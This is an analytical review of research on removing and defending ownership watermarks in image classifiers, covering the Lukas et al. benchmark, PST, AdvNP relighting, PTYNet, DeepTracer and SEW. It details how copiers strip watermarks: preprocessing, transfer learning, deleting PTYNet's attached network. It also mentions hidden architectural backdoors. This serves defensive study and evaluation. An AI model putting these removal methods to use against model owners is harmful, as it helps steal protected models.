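Guo and colleagues designed PST and also chose the thresholds it had to beat. Lukas and colleagues instead compared attacks and watermarks from many papers under one set of rules, in a benchmark presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. They ran 29 attacks against eleven schemes. The seven attacks that preprocess the input were the weakest group, often lowering the watermark success rate but seldom removing a watermark.

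The experiments run on the *Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox*, which Lukas, Jiang and colleagues published for others to use. It has four main programs: one trains an unmarked network, one embeds a watermark in it, one attacks the watermarked network and one computes a decision threshold. The benchmark uses a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 94.20%, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with 75.48%. The ImageNet images are 224 pixels wide and belong to 1,000 classes.

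### Which schemes preprocessing can reach

Three of the eleven schemes need the suspect model's weights. Uchida and DeepMarks write a message into the weights of one layer and read it back. No picture passes through the network during this check, so transforming pictures cannot affect it. DeepSigns reads the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) that certain pictures produce. An owner who can see activations can also feed those pictures into the network without the copier's preprocessing.

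DAWN watermarks the answers from the owner's service rather than the owner's model. The service returns false labels for a small share of customers' queries, 1% or 2% in the benchmark, and records those queries. A new network trained on the answers also learns the false labels, and the recorded queries and their false labels serve as the trigger set.

In the other seven schemes, the owner trains secret answers into the network, as in the rest of this report. Five of them are Adi's abstract pictures, frontier stitching, and Zhang's three schemes, which the benchmark labels Content (a pasted white square), Noise and Unrelated. The other two, Jia's scheme and Blackmarks, are new here. Jia's scheme puts a small patch on pictures of one class and gives them the label of a similar class. It also trains the network to represent the patched and ordinary pictures alike internally, so that it is hard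 to make the network lose what it learned about one without the other. Blackmarks sorts the classes into two groups that stand for 0 and 1, then alters pictures from one group until the network assigns them to the other, and each of these trigger pictures carries one bit of a message.

Lukas and colleagues tried each kind of preprocessing at several strengths:

| Preprocessing | Settings |
|---|---|
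| Autoencoder reconstruction | Bottleneck of 64 to 512 values, CIFAR-10 only |
| Gaussian noise | $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Quantisation | 3, 4 or 5 bits, leaving 8, 16 or 32 levels |
| Smoothing | Mean or median filter of size 3, or Gaussian filter with $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Flipping | Along the horizontal axis |
| JPEG compression | Quality 5 to 95 |
| Feature squeezing | Rounding to multiples of $0.5^k$, with $k$ from 1 to 6 |

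An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the bottleneck, and rebuilds the picture from them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a bottleneck of 64 keeps one number for every 48 values. Because the autoencoder has learned only from ordinary pictures, it should rebuild a cat fairly well but fail to reproduce a noise mask. Feature squeezing is nearly the same as quantisation, except that it rounds to the nearest permitted level, and the levels include pure black and pure white.

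The Gaussian filter's range is surprisingly narrow. If $\sigma$ is in pixels, as is usual, a direct neighbour at $\sigma=0.3$ has a weight of $\exp(-1/0.18)\approx 0.004$ relative to the centre. Each pixel then contributes about 98.5% of its new value, so no pixel can change by more than about 1.5% of the brightness range. At $\sigma=0.1$ the filter has no measurable effect. The 3 by 3 mean filter blurs images far more.

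### Thresholds from unmarked models

The papers that introduced these schemes mostly gave no method for choosing a decision threshold, so Lukas and colleagues measured how often innocent models pass by chance. For each scheme they generated 100 random keys of 100 triggers or message bits each. They checked every key against 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, fitted a normal distribution to the number of matches, and placed the threshold where an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time. With $\mu$ for the mean match rate and $s$ for its standard deviation, that amounts to

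$$\tau=\mu+1.645\,s$$

The resulting thresholds, in per cent, are:

| Scheme | What counts as a match | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One chosen label for pictures with a square | 7.2 | 0.18 |
| Noise | One chosen label for noisy pictures | 48.7 | 2.3 |
| Unrelated | One chosen label for foreign images | 14.9 | 0.74 |
| Adi | A random label for each abstract picture | 15.0 | 0.66 |
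| Jia | One chosen label for patched pictures | 5.2 | 16.4 |
| Frontier stitching | The true label | 53.3 | 71.6 |
| Blackmarks | A class in the right one of two groups | 62.3 | 80.7 |
| DAWN | The false label given earlier | 16.4 | 0.61 |
| Uchida | A bit read from the weights | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| DeepMarks | Correlation with the owner's signature | 39.6 | 31.8 |
| DeepSigns | A bit read from the activations | 52.5 | 58.5 |

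Random guessing explains several of these thresholds. For random labels on CIFAR-10, a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of three percentage points give a threshold of 14.9%, close to the 15.0% measured for Adi's scheme. With 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives 0.62%, close to the ImageNet thresholds for Adi and DAWN. Lukas's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2024), reprints the thresholds as whole percentages and, apparently by mistake, gives these two as 7% and 6%, about ten times too high. For a bit that an unmarked model gets right half the time, the formula gives 58.2%, and Uchida's thresholds are within a fraction of a percentage point of that.

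Content and Noise are harder to explain, because on CIFAR-10 both start from pictures of cats and expect the answer "dog". A white square in the corner leaves most of the cat visible, so an unmarked network will usually answer "cat" and match very few triggers. The noise masks have a standard deviation of 0.4 or 1.0 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, enough to bury the animal. Triggers this similar tend to match all together or not at all. If 7% of unmarked networks answered "dog" to all of them, and the others never did, the mean match rate would be 7% but the standard deviation would be about 25.5 points:

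$$0.07+1.645\sqrt{0.07\times 0.93}\approx 0.49$$

The result for this invented case is almost exactly the measured threshold, but the researchers don't publish the individual match rates that would confirm it. On ImageNet the expected answer is "stingray", one of 1,000 classes, so a network is much less likely to give that answer by chance.

These thresholds largely determine how hard the copier's task is. With 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, a copy evades the Noise test once 52 fail to match, and the Content test once 93 fail. Lukas and colleagues note that a scheme's settings affect the threshold for Content, Noise, frontier stitching and Blackmarks, and they report the highest value they found for each.

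On ImageNet the thresholds for several schemes are so low that a single match is enough to identify a copy. One match out of 100 is 1%, which is above Adi's 0.66%. An innocent model that matches each trigger with probability 0.1% would get at least one match with probability

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 0.095$$

so the owner would wrongly accuse about one innocent model in ten, not the intended one in twenty. The normal curve is a poor fit when the expected number of matches is a tenth of one match. For the copier, it means that preprocessing must stop every single trigger from matching.

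### Putting different schemes on one scale

A success rate of 30% means very different things for Content and Noise, so the researchers rescale each rate $x$ to put every scheme's threshold at 0.5 and a perfect score at 1:

$$R(x;\tau)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{0.5}{1-\tau}\,x+\frac{0.5-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

Suppose that 30% of the triggers still work after an attack on CIFAR-10. For Noise, with $\tau=0.4867$,

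$$R=\frac{0.5\times 0.30+0.0133}{0.5133}\approx 0.32$$

which is below 0.5, so the attack has removed the watermark. For Content, with $\tau=0.0717$,

$$R=\frac{0.5\times 0.30+0.4283}{0.9283}\approx 0.62$$

and the owner can still identify the copy.

The rescaled scores are easy to misread at the lower end. If no Content trigger works, $x=0$, but the rescaled score is 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.499 on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues plot rescaled scores in their charts comparing schemes, so this failed watermark would appear almost on the line that separates success from failure. Only schemes with a threshold of at least 50% can score zero. The rescaled score reliably shows which side of the threshold a watermark is on, but its distance from 0.5 cannot be compared between schemes.

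### A game between owner and copier

An attack can fail because the researcher chose a poor setting for it, and a watermark can fail for the same reason. To avoid blaming a method for bad settings, the benchmark lets both sides choose. The owner picks from the scheme's settings $d$, such as two learning rates for Adi's triggers. The copier picks from the attack's settings $a$, such as the JPEG quality. Each pair gets a payoff:

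$$V(a,d)=\begin{cases}A(\text{copy}) & \text{if } S(\text{copy})<\tau \text{ and the copy has lost at most five points}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the watermark success rate and $A$ the clean accuracy. The copier wants a high payoff and the owner a low one, and the reported result is the pair that solves

$$\min_d\ \max_a\ V(a,d)$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a median filter defeats the watermark that the owner embeds at a high learning rate and leaves the copied model with 92% accuracy, while JPEG compression defeats the one embedded at a low rate and leaves 90%. Neither filter works against the other version. The owner chooses the low rate because the copier's best response, JPEG, then leaves 90% accuracy instead of 92%.

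Lukas and colleagues call the solution a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would change alone. The example has no such pair, because an owner who knew the copier would use JPEG would switch to the high rate. In the formula, the copier moves last, so a scheme passes only if one of its settings withstands every setting of the attack.

Real copiers lack the triggers and cannot tell which filter strength has worked, so the benchmark makes preprocessing look stronger than it would be in practice. When preprocessing fails even in the benchmark, that is stronger evidence that it would fail in practice, at least within the ranges the researchers tried.

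The five-point limit requires a copy of the CIFAR-10 network to keep a clean accuracy of about 89.2%, and a copy of the ImageNet network about 70.5%. An attack that removes the watermark but lowers accuracy by 5.1 points is scored the same as one that does nothing. The limit applies to the average over all classes, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a copy could mislabel an extra half of the pictures in one class and stay within it. The researchers recommend checking each class separately, because embedding a Content or Jia watermark can make a network unlearn a whole class, which on ImageNet lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

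### What preprocessing removed

Smoothing and reconstruction removed the Adi and Noise watermarks on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues report no comparable success on ImageNet, but they did not test reconstruction there because they knew of no autoencoder that could rebuild ImageNet pictures well enough. They also list Adi among the CIFAR-10 watermarks that a copier can remove in negligible time, which is consistent with an attack that needs no training.

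The only preprocessing row in their table of individual attacks covers just the Gaussian filter, as the clearer copy in Lukas's thesis confirms. That row marks Adi and Noise as robust on both datasets, so the successful smoothing attacks described in the text must have used the mean or median filter. A Gaussian filter with $\sigma\le 0.3$ changes an image so little that watermarks would be expected to survive it, so these results are weak evidence that they resist blur.

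In the Gaussian filter's row, frontier stitching unexpectedly fails on CIFAR-10, although the text does not mention this among the successes of preprocessing. The triggers lie close to a decision boundary, but the owner's perturbations are between 0.1 and 0.25 in size, so a filter that changes each pixel by at most 0.015 should leave them largely intact. Perhaps the software measures $\sigma$ in a different unit, or the triggers are even more fragile than their design suggests. If the filter is stronger than the calculation implies, the other passes in the row are stronger evidence of robustness.

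Several things could explain why Adi and Noise survived smoothing on ImageNet, and the published scores do not separate them. Lukas and colleagues found watermarks generally harder to remove on ImageNet, and suggest this is because the task is more complex and attacks damage clean accuracy more. The filter is also milder relative to image size, since three pixels are 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but 1.3% of an ImageNet image. Removal thresholds are stricter on ImageNet too. To succeed there, smoothing must make 98 of 100 Noise triggers fail, compared with 52 on CIFAR-10, and all 100 Adi triggers, compared with 85. A blur that ruined 97 of 100 triggers would therefore count as a failure in both ImageNet tests.

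### DeepSigns and DAWN

The text reports that preprocessing also defeats DeepSigns and DAWN on both datasets. DeepSigns, however, fails because of a change to the weights. Before running any preprocessing attack, the researchers shuffle the order of the neurons in the network's hidden layers and rewire the connections to match. The network still computes exactly the same answers, but DeepSigns reads its message from the activations in their original order, so shuffling scrambles it. Under Gaussian smoothing alone, DeepSigns passes on both datasets.

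DAWN's result has even less to do with preprocessing. Its watermark exists only in copies trained on the service's answers, so the researchers had to make such a copy before they could preprocess its inputs. They queried the service with three randomly transformed versions of each picture and trained the copy on the averaged answers. Averaging usually removes the false labels, so the copy never learned the watermark. The table nevertheless lists DAWN as robust to Gaussian smoothing, which makes sense only if the researchers extracted the copy differently for that row.

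Excluding these two schemes, as well as Uchida and DeepMarks, which preprocessing cannot affect by design, leaves the seven trigger-based schemes. Preprocessing within the five-point limit removed two of the seven on CIFAR-10, or three if frontier stitching's failure is genuine, and none on ImageNet.

A copier with more resources can do better with transfer learning, which means taking a network that someone else has trained on different pictures and training it further on the stolen model's answers. This removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, and when combined with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, it removed all eleven on both datasets. On ImageNet it took about 23 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $10. The greater obstacle is data, since a successful attack required at least 500,000 unlabelled pictures for ImageNet, or about 5,000 for CIFAR-10.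 Preprocessing needs no data except the pictures used to train an autoencoder.

### Why PST did better

PST, the attack that warps every input, brought all four kinds of trigger below their thresholds on CIFAR-10. In *Free Fine-tuning*, published a year after PST, Wang and colleagues call preprocessing the biggest threat to watermarks because it does not depend on the scheme, the model or the training data. Lukas and colleagues rank preprocessing last. Judging PST's results by the benchmark's rules resolves part of this conflict. Each cell below gives the watermark success rate on CIFAR-10, followed by the points of clean accuracy lost.

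| | Perturbation | Patch | Text | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark threshold (%) | 53.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | about 15 |
| PST alone | 43 / 10 | 9 / 8 | 11 / 10 | 6 / 10 |
| PST with fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 pictures | 34 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| PST with fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 pictures | 47 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 8 / 5 |

PST without fine-tuning exceeds the five-point limit in every column, and the patch and text triggers would also pass the owner's test at the stricter threshold. An attack that changes only the inputs would therefore have scored zero here too. With fine-tuning, every cell meets both conditions, though text does so only narrowly. Guo and colleagues report the lowest success rate from five runs, and a rough correction raises the text figure from 5% to an average of about 8%, just above the threshold. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark's thresholds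 are specific to its own triggers and networks.

None of the seven preprocessing attacks matches the successful version of PST. They do not change the model's weights and need no images from its domain, labelled or unlabelled. The benchmark includes fine-tuning as a separate attack, and the researchers do not report results for combining it with preprocessing. However, they found that combined attacks could succeed where single ones failed, so their findings give no reason to doubt the PST results.

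The choice of transformations matters just as much. The benchmark's preprocessing attacks include no cropping, rotation, scaling or warping. The toolbox uses random affine transformations only to collect labels from DAWN. The remaining filters resemble those that Guo and colleagues used for comparison. Quantisation, JPEG and blur barely affected patches on CIFAR-10 in the PST experiments, so the benchmark's milder versions unsurprisingly failed to remove the Content watermark.

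Flipping is the exception because it moves the trigger, and mirroring nearly disabled Li and colleagues' corner-square backdoor. The benchmark's Content trigger is also a square in a corner, yet it survived. This may be because the researchers used random horizontal flips as data augmentation. If they also did so while embedding the watermark, the network would have been trained on the square in both top corners. Alternatively, "along its horizontal axis" may mean that the benchmark turned pictures upside down, which would probably cause a drop of more than five points. Either way, the result does not show that a patch survives geometric changes its owner has not prepared for.

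The networks themselves probably explain less, since both studies used residual networks with clean accuracies between 92% and 94% on CIFAR-10. To embed the watermarks, Guo and colleagues trained each network from scratch with the triggers included, while the benchmark fine-tuned an already trained network on triggers repeated 100 times for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times for ImageNet. Fine-tuning on repeated triggers could make the network's memory of them stronger or more superficial, but neither study tested which.

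When Wang, Li and colleagues reran PST on ImageNet, about half the text triggers survived and clean accuracy collapsed, which would also be a clear failure under the benchmark's rules. The disagreement is therefore mainly about small images. A fair test would be simple to run. It would add cropping, rotation and warping to the toolbox, let the copier fine-tune, and keep the thresholds and the five-point limit as they are.

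### The toolbox since publication

The code is still public on GitHub, where the researchers' account, dnn-security, lists it as the official implementation. According to the README, graduate students maintain it as a university project, and other researchers can add schemes and attacks. Lukas and colleagues also promise an installable package and full documentation there, but they have not published a packaged release, and users have to look up the meaning of each setting in the source code. The project specifies Python 3.6, which stopped receiving security updates in 2021, and PyTorch 1.3.1. There is no clear sign of recent maintenance, and anyone who wants to rerun the experiments will probably need to update the code first.

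Later work overlaps with the benchmark's list of attacks, though this doesn't prove that anyone reused its code. Lukas's 2024 thesis includes the same experiments and adds no geometric preprocessing. Wang and colleagues list reconstruction and smoothing among the preprocessing attacks that an owner must expect. Yang and colleagues simulate ten kinds of preprocessing while training their watermark. These include the benchmark's noise, blur and quantisation, as well as cropping, rotation and scaling, which the benchmark lacks.

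## Adversarial relighting and a watermark kept in a separate network

The benchmark's filters apply the same operation to every picture, and PST draws its warps at random. In both cases, the copier distorts a picture without checking how a network responds. AdvNP, which Wang and colleagues presented at ACM Multimedia in October 2022, instead uses optimisation to search for a change in lighting that alters a network's internal representation of the picture as much as possible within a set limit.

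Ordinary photographs show the same kinds of object in sun, shade and lamplight, so a network trained on them should tolerate a plausible change of light. But each trigger usually appears in the training data under only one lighting. The relit picture goes straight from the copier's software to the network without anyone looking at it, so it needs to look natural only to stay close to the training images.

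### How AdvNP chooses the light

The method starts from the Lambertian model, a standard description of matte surfaces. The model treats a picture $I$ as the product of the surface's own colour $R$ and a shading term $f$, which depends on the direction $N$ that each point of the surface faces and on the light $L$:

$$I = R\odot f(N,L)$$

Nine numbers describe the light: one sets its overall level, three its main direction and five its finer variation. A new light $L'$ changes only the shading, so the unknown colour cancels out:

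$$I' = \frac{f(N,L')}{f(N,L)}\,I$$

If the shading at some point falls from 0.8 to 0.4, that point becomes half as bright, whatever its colour. AdvNP then looks for the light that solves

$$\max_{L'}\ D\!\left(\varphi\!\left(\frac{f(N,L')}{f(N,L)}\,I\right),\ \varphi(I)\right)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|L'-L\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $\varphi$ is a network that turns a face into a list of numbers, $D$ measures the distance between two such lists, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any of the nine lighting values can change. A separate network, trained to relight portraits with realistic shadows, renders the result.

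This objective includes neither the trigger nor the picture's correct label. It favours any lighting that changes the representation, and earlier researchers had used adversarial relighting to make face recognition fail on ordinary photographs. Only $\epsilon$ protects the copier's customers from similar failures. Like PST, the attack works only if triggers fail before ordinary pictures do. Wang and colleagues stress that $\epsilon$ has to balance disrupting triggers against preserving accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they do not publish the value they used.

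The paper describes the attack as black-box because the copier needs no knowledge of the watermarking scheme, no original training data and no change to the weights. The optimisation still needs some network to serve as $\varphi$. A copier who holds the stolen model could use its internal features, and a public face-recognition network might also work. The paper doesn't specify which the experiments used. It also works out the method only for faces, and doesn't explain how the surface directions and $\varphi$ carry over to ImageNet classes such as dogs and teapots.

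An optional step targets visible triggers. A pre-trained network searches the picture for an unusual region, and AdvNP changes the lighting there more strongly.

### What relighting did to four kinds of watermark

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger on both ImageNet and CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs used here for face recognition. These triggers were text written across pictures, unrelated images and frontier stitching. They tested a fourth kind, a semantic trigger, on a separate dataset. A semantic trigger is part of the photographed scene, in this case an emoji sticker.

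The table gives results for VGG16 networks trained with 64 ordinary pictures per trigger sample. Each cell shows the watermark success rate and then the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Trigger | No preprocessing | AdvNP | PST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, faces | 93 / 85 | 50 / 72 | 77 / 40 |
| Unrelated image, faces | 95 / 84 | 10 / 75 | 10 / 41 |
| Perturbation, faces | 92 / 86 | 60 / 73 | 77 / 74 |
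| Text, ImageNet | 92 / 64 | 68 / 55 | 44 / 14 |
| Unrelated image, ImageNet | 94 / 60 | 5 / 50 | 1 / 15 |
| Perturbation, ImageNet | 94 / 62 | 60 / 50 | 72 / 35 |
| Sticker | 92 / 90 | 87 / 85 | 55 / 60 |

Unrelated images fail almost completely as triggers, as they did under every method in the PST experiments. Text triggers survive much better, with 60% to 68% of those on ImageNet still working in the four networks trained at this ratio. This may be because smooth lighting multiplies the brightness of a letter and of the pixels beside it by nearly the same factor, so the letter stands out about as much as before.

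On the VGG16 for faces, the extra step for visible triggers cut the share of working text triggers from 50% to 33%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 72% to 62%. The copier has to run the search on every picture, and the search presumably finds an "unusual" region in many that contain no trigger.

Wang and colleagues summarise the attack with an average success rate of 60.9%. Their tables calculate success as the relative fall in the watermark success rate, so a drop from 92% to 68% counts as 26%. This average does not measure how often a copy escapes detection. They set no decision threshold, but the ones that Lukas and colleagues measured for ImageNet give a rough guide:

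- Text triggers would still identify every copy, since the threshold for Content, the closest scheme in the benchmark, is below 1%.
- Unrelated images would probably do so too. Between 3% and 10% of them still match after relighting. An innocent network that matches each of 100 triggers with probability 0.1% would reach three matches less than once in 6,000 tests.
- Perturbation triggers would no longer identify the copy. Between 60% and 71% still match, just under the benchmark's threshold of 71.6%.

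By the relative measure, AdvNP damages frontier stitching less than any other scheme on ImageNet except the sticker, yet frontier stitching is the only scheme here whose owner would fail the test. Defeating it also lowers clean accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Wherever AdvNP noticeably weakened a watermark, on either dataset, clean accuracy fell by at least eight points, which would exceed the benchmark's five-point limit.

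The results for the sticker watermark contradict the claim that AdvNP works against all four kinds of watermark. Relighting alone left at least 87% of the sticker triggers working. Adding image scaling reduced that figure to 26% on VGG16, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 50%. These results fit the researchers' argument that a trigger resembling ordinary image content will be hard to destroy without also destroying the content.

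### Whether the optimisation helps

AdvNP clearly preserves more accuracy than PST on most of these models. On ImageNet, accuracy is nearly its only advantage, because PST usually left fewer text and unrelated-image triggers working. The PST baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, because Wang and colleagues describe PST as involving fine-tuning but don't say whether their reruns included it. On CIFAR, fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy lost to warping.

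A more useful comparison would be random relighting with the same $\epsilon$, because PST differs from AdvNP in two ways. It moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, and it does not optimise. If random relighting disrupted triggers nearly as well, the copier could skip the search, and ordinary pictures might be harmed less because nothing would be pushing their representations away from normal. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, nor did they include blur, noise or JPEG in their comparison.

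The researchers tested whether an owner could undo relighting by building a noise-removal network into the model. On face images, 13% to 31% of text triggers still worked after both relighting and noise removal, but clean accuracy fell from above 80% to between 4% and 8%. No copier could run a service with accuracy that low, so the test is weak evidence about whether the owner or the copier would succeed in practice.

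Watermark augmentation looked more promising for triggers that were unrelated images. Training on relit copies raised their success rate under attack from 10% to 86%, but raised the rate for text triggers only from 50% to 55%. Writing the text on each picture at least twice raised the text rate to 62%.

### PTYNet: putting the watermark in a second network

Five of the AdvNP researchers, including the first author, Run Wang, also worked on *Free Fine-tuning*, which proposes a watermarking scheme in response. The scheme, PTYNet, leaves the protected network unchanged and attaches a second network that contains the watermark. For the second network, Wang and colleagues used a ResNet18, trained separately on 5,000 ordinary images and 5,000 trigger samples.

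The triggers are backgrounds placed behind objects. The owner can use one fixed background for every object, search a collection for a suitable one (such as an urban street for a car), or generate a new one with an image model. The attached network learns a label for each kind of trigger background and has one more output for ordinary pictures.

Both networks receive every query, and each turns its scores into probabilities. Let $m_l$ be the main network's probability for label $l$ and $w_l$ the attached network's. The combined score is

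$$y_l=\begin{cases}m_l+\alpha\,w_l & \text{if the watermark uses label } l\\ m_l & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the attached network. The "ordinary picture" output does not enter the sum. When a customer sends a photograph of a cat, the attached network should put nearly all its probability on that unused output, which leaves the main network's answer almost unchanged.

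When the owner sends a trigger with expected label $t$, $w_t$ is close to 1. The combined model outputs $t$ if $m_t+\alpha w_t$ exceeds the main network's highest probability for any other label. With $\alpha=1$ this happens nearly always, because that probability cannot exceed 1. With $\alpha=0.75$ the trigger fails whenever that probability exceeds $m_t$ by more than about 0.75. On an Inception network, the watermark success rate was 99.8% at $\alpha=1$, 34.7% at 0.75 and 17.3% at 0.5. Clean accuracy was 67.0% at all three settings.

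Ordinary training has little effect on the watermark because the two networks share no weights. If a copier fine-tunes only the main network, the other one does not change at all. Fine-tuning them together on ordinary pictures should also change it slowly. The size of a training update depends on how strongly $w_l$ responds to the scores $z_k$ that produce it:

$$\frac{\partial w_l}{\partial z_k}=w_l\,(\mathbf{1}[l=k]-w_k)$$

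For an ordinary picture, $w_l$ is close to zero for every watermark label, so the response is also close to zero. In the fine-tuning test with searched backgrounds, more than 94% of the triggers still worked on five of six ImageNet networks, but only about 60% worked on Inception.

With this design, the owner also does not have to retrain a large model. With searched backgrounds, average clean accuracy on ImageNet went from 64.3% to 64.2%, and essentially all triggers worked. A text watermark embedded by fine-tuning with the *Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox* lowered average accuracy from 68.0% to 40.4%. This comparison probably overstates PTYNet's advantage. Better settings were evidently available, since the text-marked VGG16 in the AdvNP experiments classified 64% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 46% here.

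Generated backgrounds did much worse. Only 65.2% of the triggers worked, and clean accuracy fell six points to 58.1%. Since the main network had not changed, the drop must come from the attached network adding probability to wrong labels on ordinary pictures, so it measures false triggering.

### Blur, rotation, scaling and relighting

The table below gives watermark success rates on ImageNet, in per cent. Each column covers one protected main network with a ResNet18 attached.

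| Preprocessing | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet18 | SqueezeNet | DenseNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.6 |
| Relighting | 95.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 83.5 |
| Rotation, under 20 degrees | 86.6 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 71.1 |
| Scaling, set to 0.7 | 44.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 43.3 | 40.1 | 34.5 |

The first two rows belong together, and their starting values match the fixed-background results. The rotation and scaling tests used searched backgrounds, which had success rates of 99.8% to 100% before preprocessing. Blur was tested only on Inception, where 74.5% of the triggers survived a Gaussian filter 19 pixels wide.

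The rotation results give one figure per network for all turns of less than 20 degrees, so we cannot tell whether the watermark fades gradually or what happens beyond 20 degrees. Wang and colleagues compare PTYNet with a rival scheme that kept less than 25% of its triggers at 30 degrees, but PTYNet has no published result at that angle. The comparison with text triggers on ResNet18 is closer in angle, since fewer than 14.3% of those survived a 20-degree rotation.

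Scaling damages the watermark most, and Wang and colleagues call their method sensitive to it. Even so, the owner would still pass the verification test. Networks without PTYNet matched at most 0.2% of the triggers, so even the 34.5% match on Inception is strong evidence of copying. Wang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy under any of these transformations, so it is unknown how much accuracy a copier would lose by using stronger scaling.

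### Relighting aimed at the wrong network

Wang and colleagues attribute PTYNet's resistance to relighting to its background triggers, which they consider harder for an attacker to locate. But basic AdvNP does not locate triggers. Another explanation is that the lighting was chosen without regard to the attached network. A change that strongly disturbs one network's representation may have less effect on a network trained separately on different data.

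The PTYNet experiments use the existing AdvNP attack, and the paper does not describe re-optimising it for the new design. A copier with the weights could do so by choosing the lighting that maximises the attached network's "ordinary picture" output. Customers' pictures already score high on that output, so they would need little alteration, whereas a trigger would have to change a great deal. It is unclear whether lighting alone can disguise a background well enough, but this would be a fairer test than the published one.

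Later work has not supplied it, as far as the citation record shows. By February 2025 the publisher's page for the AdvNP paper by Wang and colleagues listed three citing works: PTYNet and two others concerning copyright testing and the ownership of image generators. Research on adversarial lighting has continued with other targets. *Light as Deception* (2025), which attacks models that combine images and text, finds that earlier lighting and colour attacks cannot both fool such models and look natural. This trade-off resembles the one in AdvNP's results, although the task differs from hiding a watermark.

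### Cutting the second network off

Someone who holds the weights can remove the watermark without relighting any images. PTYNet joins the main network only at the output, so deleting it, or setting $\alpha$ to zero, restores the original classifier and its accuracy without retraining or data. Wang and colleagues tested pruning, which removes individual weights, and more than 93% of triggers survived on Inception while the pruning rate stayed below 0.3. They did not test removing the whole attached network.

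The copier first has to notice the separate watermark network, and additions to a model can be easy to miss. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, write that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model's architecture with very few code changes, and that routine inspection may not reveal it. However, the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes automated scans of shared model files that flag suspicious sub-networks.

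PTYNet is also much easier to find than a few added lines. It is a ResNet18 with about 11.7 million weights, so adding it to a protected ResNet18 doubles the model's size, and it is roughly nine times the size of SqueezeNet. It has its own path from input to output and contributes almost nothing on ordinary pictures. A copier could discover this by switching it off and checking whether accuracy changes.

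A smaller attached network would be less conspicuous. *A Novel Framework for Digital Image Watermarking Based on Neural Network* (He, 2024) attaches a four-layer network with 0.04% as many weights as VGG16. This network also joins the main model at the output, and its own output is discarded unless the input is a trigger, so a copier who found the network could remove it just as cleanly.

PTYNet is also open to model extraction because it adds almost nothing to the service's answers unless the queries contain triggers. A network trained on the answers to ordinary pictures would therefore have no watermark to learn. *Neural Honeytrace*, presented at ICML in 2026, addresses model extraction with a plug-in watermark that needs no retraining.

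Deleting an added part does more harm to a model if the rest of the model depends on it. *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers* (2024) places extra layers between the existing layers of a language model, so that all data passes through them. A secret key in the prompt makes the model produce near-random text. Unlike in the PTYNet experiments, Masrani, Akbari and colleagues assume that a thief can find the added layers. They removed all of these layers from GPT-2, then fine-tuned what remained for 100,000 steps.

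With five added layers, the key still worked on 95.4% of prompts after removal, while accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 23.5% to 7.3%. With three, the key worked on 91.6% of prompts and accuracy fell from 25.0% to 17.7%. A single added layer gave no such protection. Accuracy fell only from 23.3% to 22.2%, and wrong keys worked on 86.3% of prompts, almost as many as the correct key (87.6%), so the owner could no longer use the key to prove ownership.

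## Watermarks built against theft and removal: DeepTracer and SEW

Someone who copies a model protected by PTYNet can cut the watermark away because it sits in a separate network. Two later schemes keep the watermark inside the protected model and defend it against other threats. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI in 2026) introduced a watermark designed to pass into copies made by model extraction. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one designed so that an attacker cannot easily erase it by reconstructing the trigger. Both papers tested some preprocessing as a side issue. A DeepTracer model accepts many altered versions of its trigger, while SEW trains the model to ignore all but the original.

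### How DeepTracer ties the watermark to the task

Yang and colleagues argue that older watermarks disappear during model extraction because their triggers contain things that ordinary pictures lack, such as abstract art or a printed word. The original network processes these with largely separate neurons. The copier queries it with ordinary pictures, which hardly activate those neurons, so the new network never learns what they do. In one CIFAR-10 test, an extracted copy gave the expected answer to only 8% of Content triggers, which means a copier would not need preprocessing to evade that scheme.

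DeepTracer builds its triggers from images of classes the model is trained to recognise. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes photographs of an aeroplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, shrinks each to 16 by 16 pixels, and arranges them in a two-by-two grid, which the watermarked model should classify as "frog".

To choose the four classes, the owner averages an unmarked network's internal features for each class, groups the averages into four clusters, and takes the class nearest the centre of each. This spreads the trigger across much of what the network has to learn anyway. The expected label is the one to which the unmarked network assigns the lowest probability for these composites.

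Training then minimises

$$L=L_{pri}+L_{wm}+0.01\,L_{intra}+3\,L_{inter}$$

where $L_{pri}$ is the error on ordinary pictures and $L_{wm}$ the error on triggers. $L_{intra}$ pulls the output features of each picture towards the average for its label, and $L_{inter}$ pushes them away from the averages for other labels. The composites therefore end up close to real frogs in the network's output.

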